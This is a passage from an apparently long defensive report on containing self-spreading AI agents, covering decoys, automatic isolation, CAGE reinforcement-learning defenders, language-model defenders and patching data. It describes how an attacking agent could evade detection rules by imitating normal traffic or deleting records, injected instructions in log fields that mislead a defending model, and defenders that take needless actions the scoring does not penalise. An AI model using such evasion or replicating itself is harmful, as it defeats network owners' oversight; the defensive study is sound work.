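| Supplies a canary credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the measurable reduction in theft came from removing the leak, and the decoy added only detection. But detection matters more in an outbreak, because an agent that finds the page missing can still attack the next machine, while one that uses the canary credential loses its access. In the outbreak model, removing the leak lowers the infection rate, and the decoy also shortens the removal time.

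The experiment tested small models against a single artificial target, and with 20 sessions per condition, the true success rate against either defence could be as high as 16%. In a later trial, an AI agent acting as a legitimate user had the correct key in its instructions but used the canary credential instead and lost its access. Larger organisations may meet the same problem, and touching a decoy will become weaker evidence of an attack as more companies give routine work to AI agents. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

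Attacking agents can also learn to recognise honeypots, but a decoy that fools an agent can reveal which model the agent runs on. *Say Shibboleth* describes fake services that require a visitor to write a short explanation before receiving something valuable. The system identified the right model among 15 about 90% of the time, using the agent's wording and any model name it gave. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the text still provided useful evidence. Knowing the model could help stop an outbreak, because the defender would know whether to contact a commercial provider or look for the machine that hosts an open-weight model.

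### Automatic isolation and playbooks

Once a detector raises an alarm, an automatic system can isolate the suspect host, usually leaving only a connection for the defender's staff. Any agent on that host can then no longer reach other machines or launch copies of itself on them. If the agent's model runs elsewhere, isolation also cuts it off from that computing power.

The Berkeley laboratory had used a version of this for years, blocking outside addresses that Bro identified as scanners. Its staff told Jung and colleagues that an attacker typically compromised a local machine within a few hours when the blocking failed, compared with days or weeks when it worked. The difference is large, although it comes from the staff's experience rather than a controlled trial. But the system couldn't handle thousands of blocks a day, and the sequential test flagged nearly 14,000 machines in the day's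 traffic. A detector that finds more intruders may therefore need a better way to deal with them.

An attacker who can make an innocent machine appear hostile may also use automatic isolation to cut off a server that the business depends on. The laboratory kept a list of critical outside machines that the system must never block. In Ghifiardi's experiments, the system accepted alarms only from a verified sensor and rejected any that were forged, repeated or more than 30 seconds old.

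A *playbook* combines such actions into a script. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacker's login to a honeypot started a script that checked the alarm, removed the attacker's password from the record, and blocked only the attacker. The attacker's first refused request came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the attacker held a valid key. A legitimate user then completed all 100 requests.

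A third of a second is negligible beside the 1.4 days that a defender would have had in the logistic model of the Toronto outbreak. Detection would take up almost all the removal time, so making the script more thorough would help more than making it faster. Because the Toronto copies shared stolen passwords, isolating a host would not stop other copies from using the passwords found on it. The script should also cancel every credential the host held, remove any login keys the agent had added to other machines, and keep the host offline until somebody has fixed the weakness.

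### If the agent tries to hide

Several of the rules above would have worked well in Toronto because the agent did not try to avoid them. For example, a defender could have written a rule to catch the agent's copies adding their own login keys to machines. Guan and colleagues warn that a criminal could also use the agent's reasoning to plan how to evade such rules, perhaps by imitating normal traffic or deleting records from a host the agent controls.

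An agent can easily avoid leaving some traces, for example by using an ordinary port instead of an unusual one. Traces of its model use would be harder to remove, because each copy has to query a model over the network or download one. Even if the agent disguises these connections, a default-deny rule can block them without identifying them.

Such a rule is easiest to apply to machines with a narrow job. A printer, a television box or a payroll server does not need to contact a language model or download one, so a defender can block the connection and treat any attempt as a strong warning sign. On a programmer's computer, which may do both every day, the same rule would interrupt legitimate work or raise so many false alarms that people would soon ignore them.

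## How do learning-based defenders work, and how well?

A playbook gives the same prewritten response to an alarm whatever else is happening on the network, whereas a learning-based defender has learned to choose its response based on everything it can observe. Most of these defenders are trained with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that researchers also use for penetration testing, but they score better by limiting what an intruder can do. In principle, such a defender can weigh the harm of leaving a suspicious server online against the harm of taking it offline. But nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, and Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning.

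### The network in CAGE Challenge 2

The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public competitions in which teams submit programs to defend a simulated network. An international defence research group runs them on a simulator called CybORG. The second challenge, held in 2022, is the easiest to follow, and *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail.

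The network supports a factory. It has 13 hosts in three sections: users' machines, the company's servers, and the operational equipment that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts with full control of one user's machine, which the defender can never take back, and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

Each turn, the defender receives a row of ones and zeros, with a fixed group of digits for each host. These summarise the alerts. Some alerts are false, because simulated users set them off, and some attacks cause no alert at all. The defender then picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 apply one of 11 operations to one of the 13 hosts:

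- *Analyse* examines a host closely for signs of an intruder.
- *Remove* clears an intruder who has only an ordinary user's access. It fails against one with full control.
- *Restore* returns a host to a clean state and clears any intruder, but interrupts the host's work.
- The remaining operations each place a different kind of decoy service on a host.

The penalty for each turn is

0.1(h − 1) + s + r + 10m

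Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers under the attacker's full control. r is 1 if the defender used *Restore* that turn, and m is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker always holds one machine, so a perfect game has a total penalty of zero.

These numbers shape what the defender learns. Restoring a server carries the same penalty as letting the attacker control it for one turn, so it is nearly always worthwhile. Restoring a user's machine carries the same penalty as ten turns of control, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise stay longer than that or use the machine to reach something more valuable.

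The defender faces three scripted attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to capture every host in one section before moving to the next. The third does nothing, to test whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

### Six turns of a game

The following turns are invented but follow the challenge's rules. The attacker has already found one of the company's servers. The defender moves first in each turn.

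| Turn | Defender | Attacker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places a decoy on the server | Scans the server's services | 0 |
| 2 | Analyses another host | Attacks the decoy and fails | 0 |
| 3 | Analyses another host | Attacks the decoy again and fails | 0 |
| 4 | Analyses another host | Attacks a real service and gains a user's access | 0 |
| 5 | Analyses the server to check an alert | Raises its privilege to full control | 1 |
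| 6 | Restores the server | Attacks the server again | 1 |

The decoy gave the defender two extra turns. On turn 5 the defender could have used *Remove* to clear the attacker without a penalty. Instead it checked first, which gave the attacker time to gain full control, and after that only *Restore* would work. But if the alert had been false, *Remove* would have wasted the turn while the attacker moved elsewhere.

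Most teams trained their defenders with a method called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). A neural network takes the row of digits and gives every action a probability. The program plays many games, and training then makes actions more likely if they led to smaller penalties than expected and makes the others less likely. PPO limits how much each round of training changes these probabilities. With a typical limit of 20%, training gains nothing by raising an action's probability from 10% to more than 12% in one round, so a few lucky games can't overturn what the defender has already learned.

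### Scores from 2022

Kiely and colleagues sorted the entries into classes. A *single-agent* entry uses the same trained policy in every situation. A *hierarchical* entry has several policies, each trained for a different attacker or task, and a selector that chooses between them. An *ensemble* has several trained policies that vote on each action. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues' team came second with an ensemble, and their paper, *Beyond CAGE* (2022), also gives the organisers' scores for a simple rule and for no defence. The table shows average penalties in 100-turn games, using the midpoint of each range that Kiely and colleagues report.

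| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Top hierarchical entry | 13.8 | 16.6 |
| Top ensemble entry | 11.4 | 19.4 |
| Top single-agent entry | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Lowest-ranked hierarchical entry | 17.4 | 57.7 |
| Rule that only restores hosts | 184.3 | 192.6 |
| No defence | 1,134.0 | 972.4 |

Learning clearly worked inside this simulator. The hierarchical class won overall, and Kiely and colleagues conclude that it was the most capable, but class explains rather little of the difference in performance. The gap between the best and worst hierarchical entries against Meander is far wider than the gap between the best entries of the three classes.

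Only one team entered a defender without a deep neural network. That defender used a search method that simulates many possible continuations before each move. It scored lowest and was so slow that the organisers could run only two games in each condition. The restoring rule was only a simple baseline. So the 2022 results don't show that learning beats rules written by people who know the network well.

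### Five defenders on a changing network

CAGE Challenge 4 was a fairer test of hand-written rules. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a test of whether teams of learned defenders could protect larger networks. Five defenders each watch one part of the network and can send the others one byte per turn. The number of machines changes from game to game, with up to six servers and ten user machines in each zone. Actions take time, so a *Restore* occupies its defender for five turns. Defenders are penalised mainly when simulated users cannot work, whether the attacker or the defence is the cause.

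The best learned entry in the competition, KEEP, came fifth of 14. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the paper on KEEP, describes it as the highest-placed entry that was not heuristic, which implies that the four above it relied at least partly on hand-written rules. Later work has closed most of the gap, according to the scores that Rice and colleagues collected:

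| Defender | Type | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner (2024) | Heuristic | 113.8 |
| Competition runner-up (2024) | Heuristic | 118.5 |
| H-MARL Expert | Learned policies under a fixed expert selector | 129.5 |
| ACDZero (2026) | Tree search | 150.0 |
| H-MARL Meta | Learned policies under a learned selector | 181.6 |
| KEEP | Learned | 193.7 |

H-MARL is a hierarchical defender published after the competition. Replacing its learned selector with an expert's rules cut the penalty by about 50 points. This hybrid is currently the strongest learned defender with public code, but it still scores worse than two heuristic entries from 2024.

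Small differences in this table mean little. Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert and got nearly the published scores, but found that KEEP's average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points, larger than the gap between first and second place. Results vary even more between training runs. When they fixed faults in KEEP's training program and trained it three times from different random starting points, the final penalties were 190, 219 and 317. If a team publishes the best of several runs, its score may partly reflect luck.

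The score also includes a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. The simulator deducts a point each time a defender requests a *Restore*, even if it discards the request because that defender is still busy. These deductions make up 41% of KEEP's total penalty and about 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL Expert beat KEEP in a direct comparison. H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes mostly from requesting fewer *Restores* rather than from limiting damage.

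### How trained defenders spend their turns

A defender can score well and still behave strangely. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recorded the true state of every host while two of the top three defenders from CAGE 2 played 9,000 games each. Both usually removed an intruder within one or two turns of a successful attack. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would have given the intruder full control at once.

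But the winning defender spent about 56% of its actions on *Remove*, and only around one *Remove* in 200 targeted a machine where it could have any effect. In 65–70% of cases where either defender used *Restore*, *Remove* would have been enough and carries a smaller penalty. Claypoole and colleagues plotted one game in which, for most of the second half, the attacker repeatedly broke into a host and the defender restored it.

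The scoring explains much of this. *Remove* carries no penalty in CAGE 2, so a defender with no more useful action available can use it on a healthy machine without lowering its score. On a real network, ending the wrong process could interrupt somebody's work. The owner of a real server would also want the weakness fixed after the first break-in, rather than a loop of attack and restoration, but the simulated defender has no action that fixes a weakness.

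Unnecessary actions remain common in CAGE 4. KEEP completes about 77 *Restores* in a 500-turn game, but Rice and colleagues found that only 46% of them were on machines with an intruder. The other 42 or so interrupted healthy machines. H-MARL Expert is more selective, with about 75% of its *Remove* and *Restore* actions combined hitting a compromised host, compared with at most 33% of KEEP's.

### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

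A defender may have to protect a network that differs from the one it was trained on. Wolk and colleagues tested this by altering the CAGE 2 network. Their best defender had a total penalty of 57 on the original network. When they swapped the identities of some users' machines, including their operating systems and the routes between them, the penalty rose to 166. Swapping two servers raised it to 172. Adding routes without changing the machines raised it only to 71.

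The defender failed to adapt because each digit in its input always stood for the same fact about the same host. It had learned which decoy to put on a particular server, and the decoy stopped working when that server ran different software. The rule that only restores hosts scored about the same on every version of the network, but its penalty was over 800, far worse than the learned defender's penalty even after the network changed.

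KEEP reduces this problem by representing the network as a graph of connected machines. It learns how to act on a machine based on the machine's type and position in the graph, and can apply what it learns to networks of different sizes. This is an advance on CAGE 2, though the same generator still produces the machines and attacks in every CAGE 4 network.

A defender can also do worse against an attacker it did not face in training. Wolk and colleagues changed Meander so that it sometimes attacked machines it already controlled, which wasted its time and reduced the damage to an undefended network. Yet their best defender's penalty in a 100-turn game rose from 19 to 27, probably because the new attacker also tried to retake machines it had lost, which the defender had never seen in training. The Toronto agent's design would also let it try to retake lost machines.

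Researchers have since trained attackers directly against the defenders. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) report that one such attacker made the penalties of four CAGE 4 defenders about seven times as large as before, on average (a 628% increase). A fairly small language model planned the attacker's strategy, and the attacker learned to avoid decoys, among other things. Masukawa and colleagues conclude that the defenders are much more brittle than tests against scripted attackers suggest.

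That seems right about the tests, but the attacker may not have found special weaknesses in the defenders. Rice and colleagues wrote a more destructive attacker by hand, without training it against anything, and it multiplied the penalties of KEEP and H-MARL Expert by about six. Much of the damage may therefore occur with any attacker that concentrates on disruption. They also added a simple rule that was given the exact list of infected hosts and ordered restorations. It recovered 67% of the extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert, even though it could act only occasionally. Both defenders apparently lost many of these points because they lacked the intruder's location.

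### From the simulator to a live network

A reinforcement-learning defender has to train in a simulator because it needs so many games, as do programs that learn penetration testing. Wolk and colleagues cite a small emulated network on which one game took 20 to 30 minutes. A million games at 20 minutes each would take 38 years on one copy of that network.

The simulator can make detection look too easy. In CAGE 2, Wolk and colleagues trained a defender that received no false alerts, missed no attacks and knew which attacker it faced. Its total penalty was 55, hardly better than the 57 of their ordinary defender, so noise in the alerts can't have been much of an obstacle. Detection is harder in CAGE 4, where Rice and colleagues kept a list of hosts that had caused an alert since their last cleaning. Only about 28% of the hosts on the list contained an intruder, and the list missed nearly half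 of the compromised hosts. Real alerts can be much less reliable than that when attacks are rare.

Claypoole and colleagues also point out that the attackers in CAGE 2 repeat attacks that have just failed, that the network never changes, and that the simulator assumes somebody already knows how to detect every attack. None of these assumptions would hold against an agent that writes its own attacks, and CAGE 4 corrects only some of them.

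Response times in the simulator are also hard to translate to real networks. Even the slowest of Wolk and colleagues' defenders computed a decision in less than 30 milliseconds. But a turn in the simulator doesn't represent a fixed number of minutes. If a defender clears an intruder in two turns, we can't infer how long that would take on a real network, where the alert may arrive days after the break-in.

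A defender against a self-propagating agent would need different penalties as well. CAGE 2's penalty for an infected user machine is only 0.1 a turn because the machine has little value. In an outbreak, that machine can launch copies of the agent on others. At the Toronto agent's fitted rate of 0.69 infections a day, leaving one host infected for two days adds about 1.4 infections in the early stages, and each of those can spread further. A defender trained with the CAGE 2 penalties may therefore learn to leave alone the infected machines that keep an outbreak going. Its designers could correct this by penalising every new infection, but they would then have to retrain and retest the defender against attackers that copy themselves.

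### Language models as defenders

A language model needs no special training on a simulated network and can give a reason for each action. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested language models as defenders in CAGE 4 by translating the alerts into ordinary words and asking a model to choose an action. They also gave the five defenders a shared code for their one-byte messages, so that each could report how badly its section was compromised and which other sections seemed to be sending attacks.

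Teams made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had an average penalty of 2,547, compared with 493 for teams of KEEP defenders. Against one attacker that concentrated on disruption, the language models did worse than no defence at all. They were also about 100 times slower, taking a second or two per decision. That delay would matter against a worm as fast as Slammer, but it is negligible against an agent that takes hours to capture a host.

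Castro and colleagues also formed mixed teams of one language model and four KEEP defenders. Of the language models they tried, o3-mini had the smallest penalty. It concentrated on analysis and decoys and avoided *Restore*, perhaps because the instructions described how *Restore* interrupts users. Its recorded reasons showed that it several times attributed a message to the wrong defender, a mistake that the score alone would not reveal. In an earlier trial, a model that had received no definition of *Remove* assumed that the action disconnected the host.

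The experiment is weak evidence about today's language models. It used small models from early 2025 and only two games per condition. The instructions also did not explain the scoring, because Castro and colleagues wanted realistic behaviour rather than a high score. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in late 2026 are far more capable as attackers than these models were as defenders. At least some of that improvement probably carries over to defence, but a defender must also avoid interrupting other users.

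A security team might be more willing to use a language model to sort alarms than to run the network. At two seconds per alarm, a single model could check 10,000 alarms in less than six hours, far faster than people could. That speed doesn't help if the model dismisses the few real attacks, and CAGE scores don't measure whether it does. A useful test would mix a few real intrusions into thousands of ordinary events, then count both the attacks the model missed and the healthy machines it would have isolated.

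Logs also contain text that an attacker can write, such as file names, user names and the addresses requested from a web server. If a language model reads them, an instruction hidden in one of these fields might make it treat an intrusion as an authorised test, or a healthy server as infected. Mantis, the decoy system described earlier, used the same weakness against attacking agents. The simulated attackers in CAGE 4 could not write messages into the alerts, so Castro and colleagues' results don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

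As a precaution, their software let the model answer only by naming a permitted action in a fixed format, and treated any other answer as doing nothing. This restriction would prevent a misled model from inventing a destructive command, although the model could still isolate the wrong server. A defender that reads only numbers can't follow a written instruction, but an attacker might still cause false alerts that lead it to restore healthy machines.

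### The cost of waiting for approval

An organisation can let an automated defender advise, act after a person approves, or act alone. Waiting for approval does more harm the faster the outbreak grows. Suppose a defender detects an intrusion in the evening and waits eight hours for someone to come to work. On a large network, an outbreak that doubles every day, as the Toronto agent's did on the logistic curve, would grow by about 26% in that time. If the agent spread ten times faster, the outbreak would grow tenfold in the same eight hours.

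Isolating a healthy host also does harm, which a defender can weigh against the harm of waiting. Let p be the probability that the host is infected, D the harm of waiting if it is, and W the harm of isolating it if it is healthy. Isolating the host at once is better when pD > (1 − p)W, that is, when p > W/(W + D).

Suppose waiting for approval would cause 20 units of harm if the host is infected. If wrongly isolating a laptop for a few minutes would cause 1 unit, the defender should isolate it when the chance of infection is above 1/21, or about 5%. If wrongly isolating the payroll database on payday would cause 100 units, the defender should wait for a person unless the chance is above 100/120, or about 83%. An alarm that is right 20% of the time, such as one triggered by four failed connections in a row inside a company, would justify isolating the laptop automatically but not the database.

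Reversible actions are better for the same reason. Isolating a host stops the agent from spreading as well as wiping it does, and does less harm if the alarm is false. The defender could therefore isolate ordinary machines on its own and leave restoration to people, who can also find out how the agent got in.

A person who supervises an automatic defender needs to know whether it has carried out an order. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the simulator discarded orders to a busy defender without an error message. When their supervising rule sent its orders immediately, only 61% took effect with KEEP and 36% with H-MARL Expert. Waiting until the defender was free improved the scores by 173 and 316 points under the destructive attacker. A person would know less than this supervisor, which was a program with perfect information, so an override should at least confirm that the action has happened.

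### The outage of July 2024

An error in a defence is much more serious when it affects every machine at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its endpoint detection and response software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

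The fault was in a file of detection settings that the company's automatic checks had let through, not in an AI system. But the damage depended on deep control over each machine and the ability to change a great many machines together, and a widely used AI defender would have both. If thousands of companies used the same trained policy, a new kind of harmless traffic could cause it to isolate healthy servers at all of them at the same time.

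Introducing updates gradually would reduce this risk, and so would a cap on the number of hosts that a defender may isolate in a day without a person's approval. But a cap could also keep the defender from containing an outbreak. In its early stages, an outbreak of I infected hosts, each infecting b others a day, adds about bI hosts a day, so a defender that may isolate at most c a day can shrink it only while I is below c/b. With a cap of 20, that limit is 29 infected hosts at the Toronto agent's fitted rate of 0.69, and fewer than three for an agent that spreads ten times faster.

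A single cap for every alarm is therefore likely to be too low in a fast outbreak or too high on an ordinary day. The organisation could allow more isolations when the evidence is strong, for example when several hosts have used a canary credential, and keep the cap low when the defender relies only on unusual traffic. It could also keep domain controllers, which handle logins for a whole Windows network, and other machines that many people depend on out of the automatic system, provided somebody is on call at night to decide about them.

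## Can weaknesses be fixed before an agent uses them?

An isolated host is safe to put back online only once somebody has fixed the weakness that let the agent in. Defenders often have time to fix a software flaw before anyone attacks it. About 60% of the flaws that attackers exploited for the first time in early 2026 had been public for more than a month. But almost a quarter were under attack on or before the day they became public, and some of the weaknesses an agent can use are not software flaws. AI has also sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them.

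### One flaw, from discovery to installation

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use. The model also wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That document is an update on a programme that gives selected defenders early access to the model.

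Somebody then has to confirm that such a flaw is real. Anthropic passes many findings to outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the software's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. The report is private so that the maintainers can patch the flaw before attackers learn of it. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner.

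The wolfSSL maintainers released a patch, but that alone did not protect the devices. Other companies build the library into their products, so each manufacturer has to add the corrected version to its own software, test it and send out an update, which the owner of each device then has to install.

Models now do much of the searching for weaknesses, and they can draft a patch and run the project's tests on it. Phones, browsers and many laptops install updates automatically. People still confirm most findings, decide whether a patch is acceptable, and choose when to update the servers a business depends on. Caution about updating servers is reasonable after the CrowdStrike outage, but waiting is also dangerous, because attackers can compare the patched code with the old code to find the weakness.

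### Flaws newer than the agent's model

Guan and colleagues gave three of their hosts flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the agent's model had finished training. The agent's program looked up documents about known flaws and added them to the model's input. With this help, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, including 13 of 27 on the host with a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, and 28 of 40 on the two hosts with flaws in Linux. The Linux flaws only raise the privileges of someone already on the machine, so the agent also needed another way in.

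For the Linux flaws, the agent had a document with public instructions for exploiting them. The result shows that a small model can apply a published method, which is easier than working one out from a brief advisory. The test network had no live internet connection, so the trials did not measure how soon an agent would find a new document by itself.

Still, instructions for exploiting a flaw can appear very early. Guan and colleagues note that an exploit for one of the Linux flaws was public before most Linux versions had a patch. Real attackers were using the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure. An agent that checked for new documents every day could therefore exploit some flaws before a careful organisation had finished testing the patch.

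### How soon do attackers use a flaw?

The security company VulnCheck records the earliest evidence of attacks on each flaw. The table groups the counts in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by how long the flaw had been public.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
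| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The share of flaws that attackers used within the first month hardly changed (38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026). The median fell mainly because more of the later attacks came within a year.

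The VulnCheck counts are a better guide to how often a patch can arrive in time than Mandiant's more alarming mean, which a few early attacks can pull down a long way. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was −7 days, meaning a week before the patch existed. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If attackers exploit three flaws 10, 20 and 30 days after their patches and a fourth 88 days before, the mean is −7 days, although prompt patching could have prevented three of the four attacks. The two companies also study different sets of flaws. The VulnCheck counts record only the first known attack on each flaw, not the damage done by later attacks such as WannaCry, which spread through a flaw whose patch had been available for two months.

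A self-propagating agent benefits most from flaws it can exploit without a person clicking on anything. These made up 62% of the exploited flaws that the security company Rapid7 counted in the second quarter of 2026, up from 53% a year earlier.

### How soon do defenders patch?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. These should be the most urgent to fix, yet the telecoms company Verizon surveyed 13,000 organisations and found that they had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, so it can't explain the decline.

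*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records from Qualys, a security company that supplied data for Verizon's report. Each record is one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of them were still open 28 days after the flaw joined CISA's list, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Organisations were fixing more than ever, but the number of records had grown by 78% in a year, to 527 million.

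Qualys gives a median of nine days from detection to repair. The difference from Verizon's 43 days probably comes from what each company counts. An organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 affected machines in a week has a fast median per machine, but it has not completely fixed the flaw. The slower measure is more relevant here because an agent can get in through any one of the ten remaining machines.

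Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap. The figures support the narrower point that people are falling behind, because the backlog at day 28 grew from 31 million records to 184 million over four years.

### What faster patching gains

Suppose the share of machines without a patch halves every H days. After t days the unpatched share is

u(t) = 2^(−t/H)

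When H is 30 days, about 89% of machines are still exposed on day 5 and 25% on day 60. The table compares this with patching twice as fast, and with a third policy in which 80% of machines update themselves on the first day and the rest follow the 30-day pattern.

| Day | Halves every 30 days | Halves every 15 days | 80% update on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
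| 60 | 25% | 6% | 5% |

Halving the patch time cuts exposure on day 60 to a quarter of what it was, but it makes little difference to an agent that arrives on day 5. Automatic updates help much more in the first week.

In the outbreak model, the Toronto agent's fitted rate of 0.69 infections a day and an average removal time of five days give a reproduction number of about 3.5 if every machine has the flaw. For a worm that needs this one flaw and chooses its targets at random, the number falls in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched, and drops below 1 once that share is under 29%. That happens on day 54 with the slower patching and on day 27 with the faster. For it to happen by day 5, the unpatched share would have to halve in less than three days. Garrity notes that CISA now tells US federal agencies to patch some flaws within three days, for example when attackers are already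 using them.

Real patching starts faster than in the 30-day example but then stalls. In the Qualys records, the unpatched share was 35% on day 28, which implies that it halves about every 18 days. At that rate it would fall to 9% after about two months and keep falling, but in the records the last 9% hardly shrinks. Those machines may have no patch available, or no owner who knows they exist, so a faster patching schedule won't fix them.

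An agent also has more flaws to choose from than a fixed-code worm. Suppose each machine has ten programs, and each program independently has a 5% chance of an unpatched flaw. A worm that carries an exploit for one of the programs can get into 5% of the machines, but an agent that can use any of the flaws can get into 40%. Halving the chance for every program would reduce the agent's share to 22%. In practice, neglected machines tend to lack many patches at once, so fewer machines would be vulnerable, but the agent would have several ways into each.

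### Programs that repair software

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested fully automatic repair in its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Seven programs attacked one another's software and patched their own. They lost points for patches that broke or slowed the software. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last. The Grand Challenge used a simplified operating system made for the event, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary software.

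DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. The organisers planted flaws in them, and seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older testing methods. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. This was a great advance on DARPA's 2016 contest, but maintainers may still reject a patch that passes a contest's tests.

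In October 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that finds the cause of a flaw, rewrites the code, and checks that the program still behaves as before. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and a person had reviewed each one before submission. That review limits how many fixes such an agent can submit, but it saves maintainers time.

### Early access for defenders

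Programmes in 2026 try to give defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, offers a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to trusted defenders. One part of Daybreak, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), has security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and then help with the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers found hundreds of bugs in the first week and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports to 19 projects. OpenAI also announced $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for users such as local governments and infrastructure operators.

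Checking findings before reporting them matters because open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, already receive more reports than they can handle. The data-transfer project cURL has ended its paid bug-reporting scheme, and the platform HackerOne has paused one of its own, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

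Few findings have led to fixes, according to Anthropic's public figures for open-source projects. The numbers of reports and patches for May are in Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and the numbers for November are in Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
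| Patch installed by users | No figure | No figure |

Between the two dates, maintainers received nearly seven new reports for every flaw they fixed, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Most of these flaws are probably real, since outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, though about 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without that check. Some of the flaws counted as unpatched may be ones that maintainers decided weren't worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some patches that are released without an announcement.

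Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The company's public ledger, which Garrity criticised for not growing after its launch in May, has since grown from 1,611 entries to 7,349. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of one finding, which will let outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed the details. Until Anthropic releases those details, outsiders cannot judge how serious most of the flaws are.

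Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to wait for volunteer maintainers. Anthropic reports that customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But these patches protect only the machines that run the new version, and no programme has published a count of those machines.

### Weaknesses that no patch can reach

The Toronto agent did about as well against weaknesses that no vendor can patch as against published software flaws. With every host given equal weight, it gained full control in 55% of attempts on the first kind and 52% on the second. The first kind included default passwords, services with no login at all, and a scheduled task that ran with administrator rights but used a script anyone could edit. (Some were mistakes in custom-built software, which its owner could correct but for which no vendor would issue an update.)

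Records of human intrusions also show the limits of patching. Exploited flaws started 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point 2026 industry wide DBIR finds* (2026). More than two-thirds still began in other ways. SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, while voice phishing (telephone calls that trick staff into giving access) accounted for 23% and stolen credentials for 16%. These figures reflect the choices of human attackers, and an agent might choose differently. But an agent that finds a stolen password or a *session token* (data that keeps a user logged in) can use it on a fully patched machine.

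The remedies are specific to each organisation, which has to change default passwords, require a second proof of identity, cancel old tokens and remove permissions that people no longer need. Software can automate some of this, but somebody has to know which permissions are unnecessary. Penetration testing can show which of these problems to fix first.

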